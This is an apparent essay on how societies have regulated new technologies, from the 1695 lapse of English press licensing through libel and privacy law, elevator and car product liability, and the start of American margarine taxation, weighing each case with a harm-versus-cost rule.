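The 1662 Act was supposed to last two years. Parliament renewed it until 1679, let it lapse, and revived it in 1685. In 1695 the House of Lords wanted to renew it again, but the Commons refused and gave eighteen reasons, recorded in *House of Commons Journal Volume 11* (British History Online).

The Commons' first reason was that the Act "in no-wise answered the End for which it was made". Parliament had passed it to stop seditious and treasonable printing, but it set no penalty for that offence and left offenders "to be punished at Common Law, as they may be without that Act". The Commons thought general law already prevented almost all the harm that the Act did.

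Most of the other reasons were about cost, and they are wonderfully specific:

- The Stationers' monopoly forced scholars to buy bad editions of classical authors at high prices.
- Imported books could rot at the docks while the importer waited for a stationer and a scholar to inspect them.
- A customs officer could not open a package of books until those two arrived, although he could not know it contained books until he had opened it.
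- Royal messengers could search any house, by day or night, on suspicion of unlicensed books.

Much of this came from the philosopher John Locke, a close friend of Edward Clarke, the member who presented the reasons. Locke mentioned the "liberty to print", but directed most of his anger at the "lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers". Deazley therefore thinks the decision had little to do with freedom of speech.

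That is mostly right, but the fifteenth reason is more fundamental. The Act banned "offensive" books without saying what made a book offensive. The Commons observed that if the Catholic James II had not lost his throne in 1688, licensers would have been suppressing books against Catholicism. (The printed journal has a stray "not" in the Commons' sentence, but the meaning is clear.) The same Act could therefore have protected either religion from the other, depending on who was king.

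The law's expiry date also helped end licensing. The Commons did not have to persuade the Lords to repeal the law, because it lapsed when the two houses failed to agree on renewing it. The government tried several times in the next few years to bring licensing back, but failed. In *An Essay on the Regulation of the Press* (1704), Defoe wrote that everyone called the freedom of the press a public grievance, but that "it is much easier to say it is so, than to prove it".

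### Seditious libel after 1695

Writers no longer needed a licence, but they could still go to prison for what they published. The government now relied on the already harsh law of seditious libel, which made it a crime to bring the state or its officers into contempt.

The leading case was *De Libellis Famosis*, which the Star Chamber decided in 1605. The defendant had written a poem mocking two Archbishops of Canterbury, including Whitgift, who had won control of licensing and was by then dead. The court held that it did not matter whether a libel was true. The crime was provoking people to revenge and disorder, which a true accusation can do as well as a false one. An injured person was supposed to go to court instead. Libels against officials were worse than those against private people, because they also brought scandal on the government. The punishment could be a fine, prison or, in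 extreme cases, the pillory and the loss of both ears.

This was general law that did not depend on the printing press. *How to Read a Libel in Early Modern England* notes that most libels of the period survive in handwritten copies. The law was also flexible enough to substitute for licensing. In a case in *Records of Judicial Cases (1670-88)*, a judge recalled that the king had asked all the judges of England how to regulate the press. They had replied that printing news without a licence was illegal anyway, because it tended to breach the peace.

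Judges also decided whether the words were seditious, leaving the jury to decide only whether the defendant had published them. Joseph Towers, whose attack on this rule appears in *Criminal Libel and the Duty of Juries*, thought it left the English with only as much press freedom as the judges chose to allow. Juries sometimes ignored the rule. *Seditious Libel*, an encyclopedia entry, describes the 1735 trial in New York of the printer John Peter Zenger, who admitted publishing criticism of the royal governor. The judge refused to let Zenger's lawyer prove that the criticism was true, but the jury acquitted Zenger.

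The jurist William Blackstone defended the arrangement in 1769, in a passage reprinted in *Blackstone's Commentaries (1765-69) on Seditious Libel*. He wrote that liberty of the press meant "laying no previous restraints upon publications", and that a writer who published something criminal had to take the consequences. He argued that a licenser would make one man's prejudices the test of truth in learning, religion and government. Bird (2020) writes in *The Revolution in Freedoms of Press and Speech* that the conventional view is that Blackstone faithfully summarized the common law, though Americans were already disputing this in the early republic.

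Blackstone also tried to answer the argument that punishment comes too late. He said that nobody could abuse the press with impunity if the courts reliably punished abuse, and that nobody could put it to any good use under an inspector. The second claim is an exaggeration, since people published plenty of good books under licensing. The first relies on deterrence, and assumes that the authorities can find the author and that the author cares about being punished. It does nothing about an anonymous pamphlet that has already spread across London. The licensing laws had contained a more modest remedy, a requirement that printers put their names on everything they printed. This makes the threat of punishment more credible without giving anyone a veto over the contents, though it also endangers a printer whose pamphlet is true.

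Fox's Libel Act of 1792 let juries decide the whole question of guilt, including whether the words were libellous, but it did not make truth a defence. England had moved from prior restraint to punishment after publication, and that punishment could still silence accurate criticism of the government. The distinction between the two still mattered in 1931, when the United States Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota law that allowed judges to shut down scandalous newspapers. The judgment, *Near v. Minnesota* (Teaching American History), cites both the English struggle against licensing and Blackstone's definition.

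### What the authorities were afraid of

Dickinson thinks that church and state restricted printing mainly to preserve their own power, perhaps without always realizing it, and presented this as care for the public. Whitgift's plan and the Stationers' petition are both good evidence of self-interest. But this was not a moral panic in Goode and Ben-Yehuda's sense. The alarm was hardly volatile, since the 1586 decree came 110 years after Caxton's press and licensing lasted, on and off, for another century. The mass media also didn't stir up the alarm, since officials were alarmed about the media.

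The authorities were also right that print was powerful. Dickinson accepts that without it Martin Luther's Ninety-five Theses of 1517 would probably have remained a local protest. The split in the church that followed contributed to wars in France, the Netherlands and Germany, and the Thirty Years' War alone killed millions of people. It is hard to say how much printing was to blame, because rulers were also fighting over land and power, and war sometimes led to more printing. The jump in foreign books for English readers in 1621, for example, came after the Thirty Years' War broke out and people looked for news of it.

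Licensing might have delayed some of this, but the English record is discouraging. The strictest decree was issued in 1637, and civil war began five years later. A defender of licensing could reply that war broke out only after Parliament had abolished the Star Chamber in 1641 and control of the press had collapsed, but the crisis had started earlier, in Scotland. Twelve days after the decree, crowds in Edinburgh rioted against a new prayer book, which Charles I had imposed on the Scottish church with the approval of his own bishops. Licensers were looking for heresy and sedition, so they could pass an orthodox book that would get people killed. A licenser would have passed the prayer book, and he would have had little reason to stop the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a manual for prosecuting witches that appeared in the 1480s with a papal bull at the front.

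The authorities also made a more basic mistake in counting harm. Elizabeth's ministers feared that Catholic and Puritan books would weaken the queen's church, and they were probably right. In the terms of the rule p × e × H > C, their estimate of p was good. But they included in H the possibility that people would change their religion, which few people in England would now call a harm. Some of the real suffering came from the government's response. It executed the Jesuit writer Edmund Campion in 1581, and it would be strange to count his death as a harm caused by printing. Charles II had a better argument, because a civil war does terrible harm whichever side wins.

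Finally, the technology threatened the people who judged its risk. Bishops decided which books endangered the church, and secretaries of state decided which endangered the government. They would suffer from a missed harm, while a false alarm would hurt readers, scholars and the poorer printers. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms adopt a technology too early because other people bear much of the damage. The licensers had the opposite incentive, because an official who passed a seditious book could expect trouble, while one who refused a harmless book would probably never hear of it again.

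## Cheap newspapers, cameras and the law of libel and privacy

England's licensers had worried about what people would print about church and state, but by 1890 some Americans were more worried about what newspapers would print about private individuals. Publishers could now sell papers cheaply to a huge public, and photographers no longer needed their subjects to sit still. George Eastman began selling the first Kodak, a small hand-held camera, in 1888.

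### The right to be let alone

In *The Right to Privacy*, the Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis (1890) argued that the law had to respond to instantaneous photographs and prying newspapers, which had invaded "the sacred precincts of private and domestic life". They wrote that gossip had become a trade and that its victims suffered more than they would from a bodily injury. They also feared that gossip harmed readers by crowding out serious news and creating demand for more gossip.

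Libel law did not help, because it protected a person's reputation and not their feelings. To win, a plaintiff had to show that a publication lowered them in other people's eyes. A newspaper that published embarrassing facts about a marriage could also usually defend itself by proving them true.

Contract law had once filled part of the gap. In an English case of 1888, a photographer tried to sell copies of a portrait he had taken of a woman, and the court stopped him because he had broken an implied term of their contract. The judge asked her lawyer about a picture taken "on the sly", and the lawyer conceded that there would then be no contract to enforce. Warren and Brandeis saw that new cameras had made this the important case. The cameras were fast enough that people no longer had to sit for a portrait, so a stranger could photograph them without first agreeing to any terms.

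Warren and Brandeis's article is at its best where it identifies a particular protection in general law and explains how a new technology had removed it. Their remedy was also fairly mild. Victims would sue for damages, and courts would issue injunctions "in perhaps a very limited class of cases". Warren and Brandeis did not ask anyone to license cameras or inspect newspapers before publication. They argued that judges could do this without a new statute because courts already stopped people from publishing others' private letters and diaries. The right would not cover matters of public interest, so a newspaper could mention a speech impediment in a candidate for Congress but not in a shy private citizen.

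Warren and Brandeis offered little evidence of harm. They wrote that there could be "no doubt" that the law should protect privacy, and that people had felt this for years. The one recent American dispute they cited involved Marion Manola, an actress secretly photographed by flashlight while performing in tights. A court had already granted her a temporary injunction, and nobody turned up to oppose it. They did not estimate how often such things happened or give evidence that gossip was damaging public morals.

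In the terms of the rule p × e × H > C, Warren and Brandeis described H vividly but guessed at its size. Thin evidence is less of a problem for liability than for a ban, since a defendant pays only after a court has looked at a particular injury, but publishers still have to guess what courts will decide. Warren and Brandeis admitted that the line between public and private would have to be elastic, and that this would make the law uncertain.

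### Flour of the Family

Twelve years later, New York's highest court considered their idea. According to LexPlug's summary of *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co*, a flour company and a box maker had printed about 25,000 posters with Abigail Roberson's portrait and the slogan "Flour of the Family" without asking her. The posters appeared in shops and warehouses, and Roberson sued.

Roberson lost by four votes to three in 1902. The majority found no right to privacy in the common law and worried that inventing one would bring a flood of lawsuits, some of them absurd. If she could stop a poster because it distressed her, somebody else might stop a newspaper from commenting on their looks or conduct. The majority added that the legislature could easily pass a rule limited to advertising.

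The legislature did so in 1903. Its statute made it a misdemeanour to use a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent, and allowed the person to sue for damages and an injunction. Nobody had to speculate about the harm, because a court had already described it in detail and declined to remedy it. The rule also put little burden on advertisers, who could hire somebody else if they could not get one person's consent, and could find out in advance whether a poster was legal.

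The statute was much narrower than Warren and Brandeis had wanted. They had mainly wanted to curb newspaper gossip, but New York's courts later interpreted the statute as not covering news reports. Other states went further, and the *Media Law Handbook* reports that most legal scholars trace modern American privacy rights to the 1890 article. Courts in England, Canada and Australia, which shared the same common law, did not recognize a right to privacy.

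### The governor and the parrot

Pennsylvania also passed a law about pictures in 1903. During the 1902 election for governor, Charles Nelan, a cartoonist at a Philadelphia newspaper, had drawn the Republican candidate, Samuel Pennypacker, as a parrot trained by the party boss Matthew Quay. Pennypacker won, and in January state legislator Frederick Taylor Pusey introduced a bill against drawing people "in the form or likeness of a beast, bird, fish, insect" or other animal. Nelan responded by drawing Pusey as a cat. According to Carlson's *Pennsylvania once tried to make it a crime to mock the governor*, other cartoonists noticed that the bill did not cover vegetables and drew its supporters as tomatoes and beer steins.

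Pusey's bill died, but Republicans replaced it with a broader one that made publishers personally responsible for libels in their papers. *Pennypacker & The Pussycat* (2013), a history from the Comic Book Legal Defense Fund, quotes a clause about newspapers that drew attention to a libel with pictures, cartoons, headlines or large type. In those cases, the jury could award punitive damages, meant to punish the publisher, on top of compensation for the victim. One legislator admitted he felt pressured to support the bill in exchange for $400,000 for his district.

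According to the Historical Society of Pennsylvania, more than 300 newspaper owners and editors came to a hearing on April 21 to protest. Pennypacker signed the bill three weeks later. Public outrage kept officials from ever enforcing the law, and the state repealed it in 1907, according to the Society's catalogue entry for *Mutual Admiration political cartoon, 1903*. The share of the harm it prevented, e, was probably negative, because the law gave cartoonists across the country a new reason to mock the governor.

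Pennypacker had a much weaker case than Roberson. He could already sue for libel if a newspaper published a false accusation against him. Existing law did not protect him from ridicule, but nobody took the cartoon of him as a parrot literally, and because he was governor, ridicule was part of how voters judged him. Pennsylvania's law protected the politicians who passed it, unlike New York's statute, which protected people from companies that used their faces to sell flour.

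### New York Times v. Sullivan

The most important American libel case arose from a full-page advertisement that the *New York Times* ran on March 29, 1960, appealing for support for the civil rights movement and the legal defence of Martin Luther King. The advertisement described how the police had treated student protesters in Montgomery, Alabama, and got several details wrong. The students had sung the national anthem, not "My Country, 'Tis of Thee". The police had gone to the campus in large numbers but had not surrounded it. Nobody had padlocked the dining hall, and King had been arrested four times, not seven.

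L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, sued, although the advertisement did not name him. About 35 of the day's 650,000 copies had gone to Montgomery County. Sullivan did not try to prove he had lost any money, and none of his witnesses said they had believed the charges against him. But Alabama law presumed that a libel did damage, and the only defence for a statement of fact was to prove it true in every detail. The jury awarded Sullivan $500,000, the full amount he had sought.

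Others brought similar suits. *Unprotected Categories*, a textbook chapter on free speech law, describes how opponents of civil rights searched the movement's publications for factual errors, found people who could claim an injury, and won large awards from all-white juries. A second suit over the same advertisement had produced another $500,000 verdict, and three more sought a total of $2 million.

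Liability on this scale can suppress speech even without a licenser. The advertisement sold for about $4,800. A newspaper that looked only at the money would refuse it if the chance of losing one $500,000 suit was above 1%, or if the chance of losing all five was above about 0.2%. The newspaper could be certain of the main charges and still not be that sure which song the students sang. It would also pay all the damages, while readers and protesters got most of the benefit.

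In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), the United States Supreme Court threw out the verdict. Justice William Brennan wrote that people who criticize officials will sometimes get facts wrong, and that making them guarantee every fact would silence accurate critics too. Critics might withhold a true charge that they believed because of "doubt whether it can be proved in court or fear of the expense". Allowing truth as a defence did not solve this problem. The Sedition Act of 1798, which made seditious libel a federal crime, had allowed that defence, and Americans had still come to regard the Act as unconstitutional.

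The Court therefore held that a public official cannot recover damages for a false statement about official conduct without proving "actual malice". This means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and has nothing to do with spite. The justices also required evidence of "convincing clarity", and found that Sullivan did not have it. The *Times* had been careless in failing to check the advertisement against its own files, but this did not prove actual malice.

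Brennan borrowed much of this from *Coleman v. MacLennan*, a 1908 Kansas decision involving a state attorney general running for re-election. The Kansas court explicitly compared the public's gain from discussing candidates with the chance of injury to private character. It held that the gain was so large, and the chance of injury so small, that the law should protect honest mistakes. This is an argument from asymmetric risk in which restriction is the worse mistake. Like Warren and Brandeis, the Kansas judges did not measure either side of the comparison.

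### Choosing which mistake to make

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer later turned this reasoning into a general theory of the chilling effect, which occurs when a law aimed at something else deters lawful speech. His *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978) starts from the fact that courts make mistakes and speakers know it. Someone with a true story cannot be sure of winning a libel case, so they may stay silent. A stricter libel law stops more falsehoods but silences more people telling the truth, and a looser one does the opposite. Lawmakers cannot eliminate both mistakes, so they have to decide which they would rather make.

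Schauer answers that the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that protects free speech, treats wrongly silencing someone as the worse mistake. The rules should therefore protect some worthless speech to protect valuable speech that looks similar. Criminal courts similarly require proof beyond reasonable doubt. They accept that some guilty people will go free, because convicting an innocent person is worse.

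If punishing a true statement is nine times as bad as letting a false one go unpunished, a court should punish a statement only when it is more than 90% sure that the statement is false. If the two mistakes are equally bad, anything over 50% is enough. Two judges who agree about the evidence can therefore reach different verdicts because they weigh the two mistakes differently.

Schauer's theory does not justify the figure of nine. It explains what to do once we know that silencing true speech is worse than allowing false speech, and Schauer bases that judgment on the First Amendment rather than on data. Data would be hard to get, since editors rarely disclose which true stories they were too afraid to print. The harm of falsehood is also easy to understate. The Kansas court compared a benefit to the public with an injury to one candidate, but a false story about a candidate also misleads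 voters.

Courts have not applied the idea consistently either. Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky (2026) point out in *Chill* that the Supreme Court has sometimes struck down laws solely because they might chill speech, and at other times dismissed the concern. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), for example, it refused to hear a complaint that army surveillance was frightening peaceful protesters into silence. They conclude that justices invoke chill when it helps them reach the result they want. They propose that courts normally strike down a law that chills speech unless the government can justify it. This would make outcomes more predictable, but like the innovation principle, it would do so by settling who bears the burden of proof.

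### The people Sullivan leaves without a remedy

One objection to *Sullivan* is that it leaves some people harmed by false stories without compensation. An official might prove that a story was false and ended their career, and still lose because the reporter had made an honest mistake. The Kansas court had accepted this, writing that a plaintiff must show actual malice "or go remediless". The Supreme Court later extended the rule from officials to other public figures, who may have less power and no official duties for the public to scrutinize.

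One of them, the former Harvard law professor Alan Dershowitz, asked the Court to overrule *Sullivan*. Dershowitz had defended Donald Trump at the 2020 impeachment trial, and sued CNN for $300 million, alleging that it left out a key part of his argument. As CBS News reported in *Supreme Court turns away Alan Dershowitz's defamation case against CNN*, the lower courts ruled for CNN because Dershowitz had no evidence of actual malice. He told the Supreme Court that its precedent denied public figures "any remedy for egregious misrepresentations". CNN's lawyers replied that the standard protects the speech a democracy needs and still leaves public figures an effective remedy.

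The Court declined to hear the case on June 29, 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissented in *Dershowitz v. Cable News Network, Inc.* (2026) and would have reconsidered the standard for public figures. Thomas argued that the standard has no basis in the Constitution's text or history, and that the founding generation thought public figures had, if anything, stronger claims to damages than other people. If he is right about the history, there is good reason to doubt that the Constitution requires the standard. But it could still be the right trade between the two mistakes, and a legislature could still choose it.

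Plaintiffs can sometimes meet the standard. In August 2026 an Alabama jury found actual malice and awarded $9.25 million to Kai Spears, a college basketball player whom the *New York Times* had wrongly placed in a car at a fatal shooting. Mondaq's *Lessons From Kai Spears v. The New York Times Co* describes this as the first defamation verdict against the paper in more than 50 years. The long gap could mean that the paper seldom publishes damaging falsehoods or that most of the people it injured never had a realistic case, and the verdict alone doesn't show which.

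Judges can also change the balance without overruling precedent. In November 2026 a federal judge in Florida allowed Trump to proceed with part of a $15 billion suit against the *Times* over reports that he had evaded taxes. The judge reasoned that anyone who makes such an accusation without an explicit opinion from a qualified source must have reason to doubt it. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz objects in *Did A Florida Federal Court Turn The Actual Malice Standard On Its Head?* (2026) that this comes close to presuming actual malice whenever a reporter does not consult an expert. The objection seems justified, because reporters would have to pay for an expert opinion or drop the story, even if it was true.

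A different remedy might reduce both losses. *Sullivan* is about damages, and most of its reasoning concerns the fear of having to pay enormous sums. If a court could declare a statement false without awarding money, an official could clear their name without threatening to bankrupt a newspaper. The newspaper would still have to pay its lawyers, so the fear of being sued would still discourage some reporting.

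### Which way the asymmetry runs

Warren and Brandeis thought that publishing a true fact about someone's private life could be worse than suppressing it. Brennan, who was concerned with the conduct of officials, thought that suppressing a true charge was worse than leaving a false one unpunished. These views are compatible because they cover different subjects, but people disagree about which subject a case belongs to, as they might with a college athlete whose team is in the national news.

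Restricting the press and leaving it free can both do irreversible harm, so irreversibility alone does not settle whether to regulate. Nobody can make readers forget a published secret, or rerun an election because voters never saw a true story about the winner. Pennypacker could have described an asymmetric risk by saying that ridicule does lasting damage to a governor's authority, and the editors at the hearing could have done the same by saying that fear does lasting damage to a free press. To choose between them, a legislator would have had to decide whether a governor's embarrassment counted as a harm at all, and then estimate how much honest criticism the law would suppress.

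## Elevators, motor cars and liability for dangerous products

Nobody doubted that falling down an elevator shaft was a harm, though people could reasonably disagree about whether a governor's embarrassment was one. New York City's health department was counting elevator deaths by 1870. Dickinson nonetheless presents the elevator as a "cautionary tale" for anyone who wants special laws for today's technologies. The elevator is a useful case because accident records let us compare the fear with the harm.

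### Otis and the nervous shoppers

Early hoists deserved their bad reputation. Elevator World's *The Other Otis Legend* gives figures published in 1848 for British mines, where broken ropes and chains caused 89 of 415 deaths. Elisha Otis, a mechanic from a bedstead factory in Yonkers, New York, built a brake that held the platform if the rope broke, using a spring-loaded ratchet that caught in notched rails. At New York's Crystal Palace in 1854, Otis stood on a platform high above a crowd and had an assistant cut the rope, and the platform dropped a few inches before stopping.

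In 1857 the Haughwout department store in New York installed the first passenger elevator. According to Dickinson, customers refused to ride in it and the store took it out. Hotel guests, who had luggage to move, were more willing to use elevators.

Courts dealt with the early accidents under ordinary negligence law. In his treatise on the subject, which had reached a second edition by 1905, James Avery Webb explained that an owner had to take reasonable care and that following industry practice was not always enough. Legislatures then added what Dickinson calls an "avalanche" of statutes about ropes, brakes and operators, some of them "comically misguided".

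Dickinson accepts that hoists before Otis put people in "genuine peril", and that some of the later fear of elevators was based on real risk. The dispute is therefore about how large the danger was and whether the statutes addressed it.

### What killed people

The architectural historian Lee Gray collected the surviving figures in Elevator World's *Elevator Accidents 1870-1920 Statistics* (2019). In Chicago, elevators killed an average of 13 people a year in the 1880s, 15 in the 1890s and 17 from 1901 to 1905. A later count that included the rest of Cook County found 401 deaths between December 1904 and March 1916, or about 35 a year. Nationally, a search of newspaper clippings found 971 deaths between January 1913 and July 1918, and probably missed some. These are counts rather than rates, so any single ride may still have been quite safe.

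Gray also read more than 1,000 descriptions of accidents for Elevator World's *Elevator Accidents 1870-1920* (2019). Most happened in factories, warehouses and other industrial buildings, where freight elevators were little more than open platforms. Workers fell into shafts, got caught between the platform and the floor, or leaned over a gate to look for the elevator and were hit as it came down. Very few accidents involved a mechanical failure, and the part that broke was usually the rope.

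Passengers also died at the doors. In 1906 Frank Parkhurst was waiting on the seventh floor of Chicago's Reliance Building when he saw the shaft doors half open and stepped through. The car was a floor below, and he was crushed between it and the wall. Otis's brake, designed to stop a falling car, could not have helped him. People had good reason to fear elevators, but the plunge that Otis staged for the crowd was not the main danger.

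The remedy for accidents like Parkhurst's was an interlock. This device stops the car from moving while a door is open or unlocked, and keeps each door locked unless the car is at that floor. Oakes and Dickinson (1921), in *Results of a Survey of Elevator Interlocks*, estimated that well-designed interlocks might prevent 73.8% of fatal elevator accidents. (This Dickinson was an engineer at the US Bureau of Standards, not the law professor.) Ordinary latches were a poor substitute because 30% of those the Bureau checked were out of order.

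Interlocks broke too, and in the parts of Pennsylvania that the Bureau surveyed, where the law required them, they had failed at 9.2% of landings. If failures were no more common where people got hurt, a legal requirement would have prevented about two-thirds of deaths, which is a very high value of e in the rule p × e × H > C. Yet New York City still had no interlock requirement when the Bureau did its survey in 1918 and 1919, almost 50 years after the city began publishing the deaths.

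On this evidence, the elevator looks more like a missed harm than a false alarm. If the Bureau's percentage held in Cook County, interlocks could have prevented nearly 300 of the 401 deaths, although some of those deaths occurred before reliable interlocks were available.

### Sorting the statutes

The statutes that Dickinson groups together had quite different purposes. Rules about rope strength, brakes and automatic doors dealt with known causes of death. Many states also barred anyone under 18 from operating an elevator that travelled faster than 200 feet a minute. The age limit was more reasonable then than it may sound now. Elevator World's *The M-C-K Automatic Safety* notes that most American buildings still had manually controlled doors in the early 1920s. With these doors, a careless operator could leave a shaft open for the next person to walk into.

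Minnesota's 1901 law, which required licensed operators in cities of more than 50,000 people, is harder to judge. Licensing had the same safety rationale, but the law left out small towns, where the Bureau's engineers found that elevators often received the least maintenance.

Dickinson suggests that the law must have pleased the elevator operators' union, which had organized 90% of the elevator men in St. Paul. That seems likely, since licences keep out competitors. But the newspaper report Dickinson cites is from May 1902, 13 months after the statute, and describes a ban on unlicensed operators as the union's "next move". The report shows that the union had something to gain from licensing, but not that it got this law passed.

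New York's 1919 law is the hardest to call a safety rule. It barred women from operating elevators before 7 a.m. and required employers to give them seats. The governor said he was protecting women's health, while some of the women complained that the real aim was to give their jobs to men. Neither explanation has much to do with elevator accidents, and fear of elevators can hardly explain a law that let women operate them later in the day. The law is good evidence that people can use safety legislation for other ends, but not that there was a panic about elevators.

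Elevators had no national safety standard until the 1920s. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a code in 1917, began a complete revision within months, and invited the Bureau to help in 1918. The drafters disagreed most about door protection, so the Bureau sent people to inspect thousands of landings. This was a sensible way to write rules, but the rules were not precautionary, because the harm had been on record for decades. The history of elevators is therefore weak evidence about whether lawmakers should act before anyone has proved a harm.

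### No contract, no claim

Dickinson also argues, correctly, that general principles of negligence largely governed early elevators. But those principles were little help to some victims.

Richard Ziemann polished brass and iron at a Milwaukee wire works, where his employer was testing a new freight elevator it had not yet accepted from the manufacturer. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *Ziemann v. Kieckhefer Elevator Manuf'g Co* (1895), he was working in the basement two or three feet from the shaft in December 1892 when the elevator stuck at the fourth floor and its cable kept unwinding. The elevator then broke free and fell four storeys, and the loose cable caught Ziemann's leg and threw him against the ceiling. He fell, unconscious, to the bottom of the shaft, and the elevator landed on him.

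Ziemann sued both his employer and the manufacturer, alleging among other things that the platform was too big for the shaft. The manufacturer argued that even if everything he said was true, he had no claim against it. The court agreed, because he had no contract with the manufacturer.

Under the privity rule, a maker generally owed a duty to build a product carefully only to the person who bought it. The rule came from *Winterbottom v. Wright*, an English case of 1842 in which a mail-coach driver, hurt when his coach broke down, sued the contractor who had promised the postmaster-general to keep it in repair. One judge, Lord Abinger, warned that if the driver could sue, so could every passenger and passer-by, with "absurd and outrageous consequences". New York's judges later gave much the same reason for rejecting Abigail Roberson's claim. Speculative fears can stop courts from providing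 a remedy, just as they can lead legislatures to restrict a technology.

The general rule had an exception for "imminently dangerous" things, such as mislabelled poison. Justice Pinney refused to apply it to Ziemann's elevator because elevators were "in such universal use". That is a weak argument, since a widely used machine can still kill people, as elevators in Chicago were doing about 15 times a year. Dickinson accurately cites the case as one in which judges declined to single out elevators for special treatment, but the general rule they applied instead protected the company that had built the elevator from liability to the man underneath it.

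Ziemann could still make a claim against his employer, and building owners also had a duty of care. Since so many people died at badly maintained doors, owners were often the right people to sue. But the survey suggests the threat of lawsuits had not persuaded them to maintain their latches.

### The Buick wheel

New York's highest court removed the privity rule for cars in 1916. Donald MacPherson had bought a Buick from a dealer and was thrown out when a wheel made of defective wood collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and had not inspected it. Under the old rule, Buick owed a duty only to the dealer. Cardozo (1916), in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, pointed out that the dealer was the one person almost certain not to use the car.

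Cardozo held that a manufacturer must take care, whether or not it has a contract with the injured person, if two things are true:

- the product is reasonably certain to endanger people if somebody makes it carelessly;
- the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it again.

He based this rule on earlier New York cases in which courts had allowed claims over a scaffold and an exploding coffee urn. He also mentioned a lower court's decision against the Otis Elevator Company, without saying whether it was right.

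The decision gave manufacturers a stronger financial reason to inspect the parts they bought. Buick's supplier had provided 80,000 wheels, and none had previously proved to be made of defective wood. Suppose one wheel in 80,000 will collapse and cause $8,000 in harm. An inspection that catches the bad wheel is then worth up to 10 cents a wheel, but a company that never has to pay for the injury has little financial reason to spend even one cent. Liability makes the company weigh the harm against the cost of inspection, even if legislators know nothing about wheels.

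This is a good example of what Dickinson recommends. The court did not need a statute about cars, and the principle covered products that nobody had yet invented. But Chief Judge Willard Bartlett dissented, partly because a long line of precedents favored Buick. He wrote that at eight miles an hour, a bad wheel was no more dangerous on a car than on a carriage. He thought the legislature should change the old rule if it was out of date.

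Other courts took a long time to follow. Van Detta (2026), in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, describes how New York's own lower appeal courts resisted or misread the decision for decades. Massachusetts adopted it in 1946, in the case of a woman whose face had been burned by perfume. In 1928 Mississippi's highest court overturned a verdict against Ford over a defective truck part that had sent a driver into a ditch and killed him. Mississippi kept the privity rule until 1966 and was the last state to give it up.

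One defence of the slow courts is that privity was useful. Van Detta reports the legal scholar James Henderson's suggestion that judges used it to screen out claims whose facts were too messy to try. Courts do need some way to screen out such claims, but whether someone has a contract with the manufacturer is a poor guide to how hard the facts will be to establish, and the facts in Ziemann's case were not especially obscure.

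### A man with a red flag

Britain regulated road vehicles by statute much earlier. According to Grace's Guide's *1865 Locomotive Act*, the Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns. At least three people had to be in charge, one of whom walked 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Mental Floss' *Ridiculous U.K. Traffic Laws of Yore* treats this as a joke, but the wording it reproduces shows that Parliament was worried about horses, which could bolt at the sight of a steam engine. The man with the flag had to warn people riding or driving them.

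The direct burden is easy to work out. A 20-mile trip through the countryside took at least five hours, and the owner needed a crew of three. The crew requirement was only a modest change for a heavy engine pulling wagons, because UK Parliament's *Locomotive Act 1861* already required two people, but it was absurd for a small private car. The same rule became far more burdensome when the technology changed, which is the problem Dickinson warns about. The loss from cars that British engineers never tried to build might be larger still, but it is much harder to estimate.

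The UK Parliament relaxed the rules in stages. In 1878 it dropped the flag for England and let the walker go just 20 yards ahead, but told him to help horses past. The *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* then exempted most vehicles under three tons. A barrister explained in Commercial Motor's *The Law of Locomotives* (August 1916) that the 1865 Act still applied to heavy locomotives.

Light cars were free of the Act after 31 years, but Wisconsin took more than twice as long to abandon the rule that defeated Ziemann. Its supreme court did so in 1959, in a decision that Beilfuss (1967) quotes in *Dippel v. Sciano*. Precedents, like statutes, can outlive their purpose. Parliament could change the law for a whole class of vehicles at once, whereas American judges in each state had to wait for an injured person to bring the right case.

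### Where liability works

In *Dippel*, Wisconsin's court went further than *MacPherson* and held that a seller who took every possible care must still pay for injuries from a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. Beilfuss reasoned that sellers can insure themselves and spread the cost through their prices, and that manufacturers are best placed to control quality. This makes liability useful even when a victim cannot prove carelessness, though the victim must still show that a defect caused the injury.

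Elevators and car wheels are close to ideal cases for liability, because the injury happens at once, often in front of witnesses, and an expert can examine the broken part. Even so, 74 years passed between *Winterbottom* and *MacPherson*, and another 50 before the last state followed. The delay had more to do with who was allowed to sue than with doubt about what had happened. When an injury takes years to appear, or looks like an ordinary illness, the victim may not know whom to sue, which is one reason to consider premarket approval.

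## Margarine taxes and the first American food and drug law

Food and medicine often injure people in this way. An American who felt ill in the 1880s could seldom tell which meal was to blame, and any of them might have come from a factory in another state. Congress taxed margarine, a cheap substitute for butter, in the Oleomargarine Act of 1886, and banned adulterated and mislabelled food and medicine in the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. Newspapers raised the alarm and businesses lobbied both times, but margarine was probably about as safe as butter, while some of the medicines covered by the 1906 act contained opium.

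### "Bogus butter"

The French chemist Hippolyte Mège-Mouriès invented margarine in 1869 by pressing an oil out of beef fat and churning it with milk. It reached America within a few years and sold well to working-class families, who often could not afford butter. T. L. McAlpine's *Oleomargarine and Butterine*, an 1886 attack on the trade, gives export figures that explain the dairy farmers' alarm. In 1880 the United States exported almost twice as much butter as margarine and margarine oil, but by 1885 the proportions had nearly reversed.

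A national dairymen's association, whose appeal McAlpine reprints, wanted Congress to close every margarine factory. It told farmers that the issue mattered far more than the tariff, because it affected the income of everyone with a share in the country's 18 million dairy cows.

The public heard more about health. McAlpine's book warned of refuse from stables and slaughterhouses, nitric acid, and "loathsome parasites". In 1884 the Macon Weekly Telegraph and Messenger, a Georgia newspaper, reported that a New York inquiry into bogus butter had already made "fearful discoveries". The inquiry's first witness was a merchant who sold about 240 tubs a day and branded them as oleomargarine in his own store.

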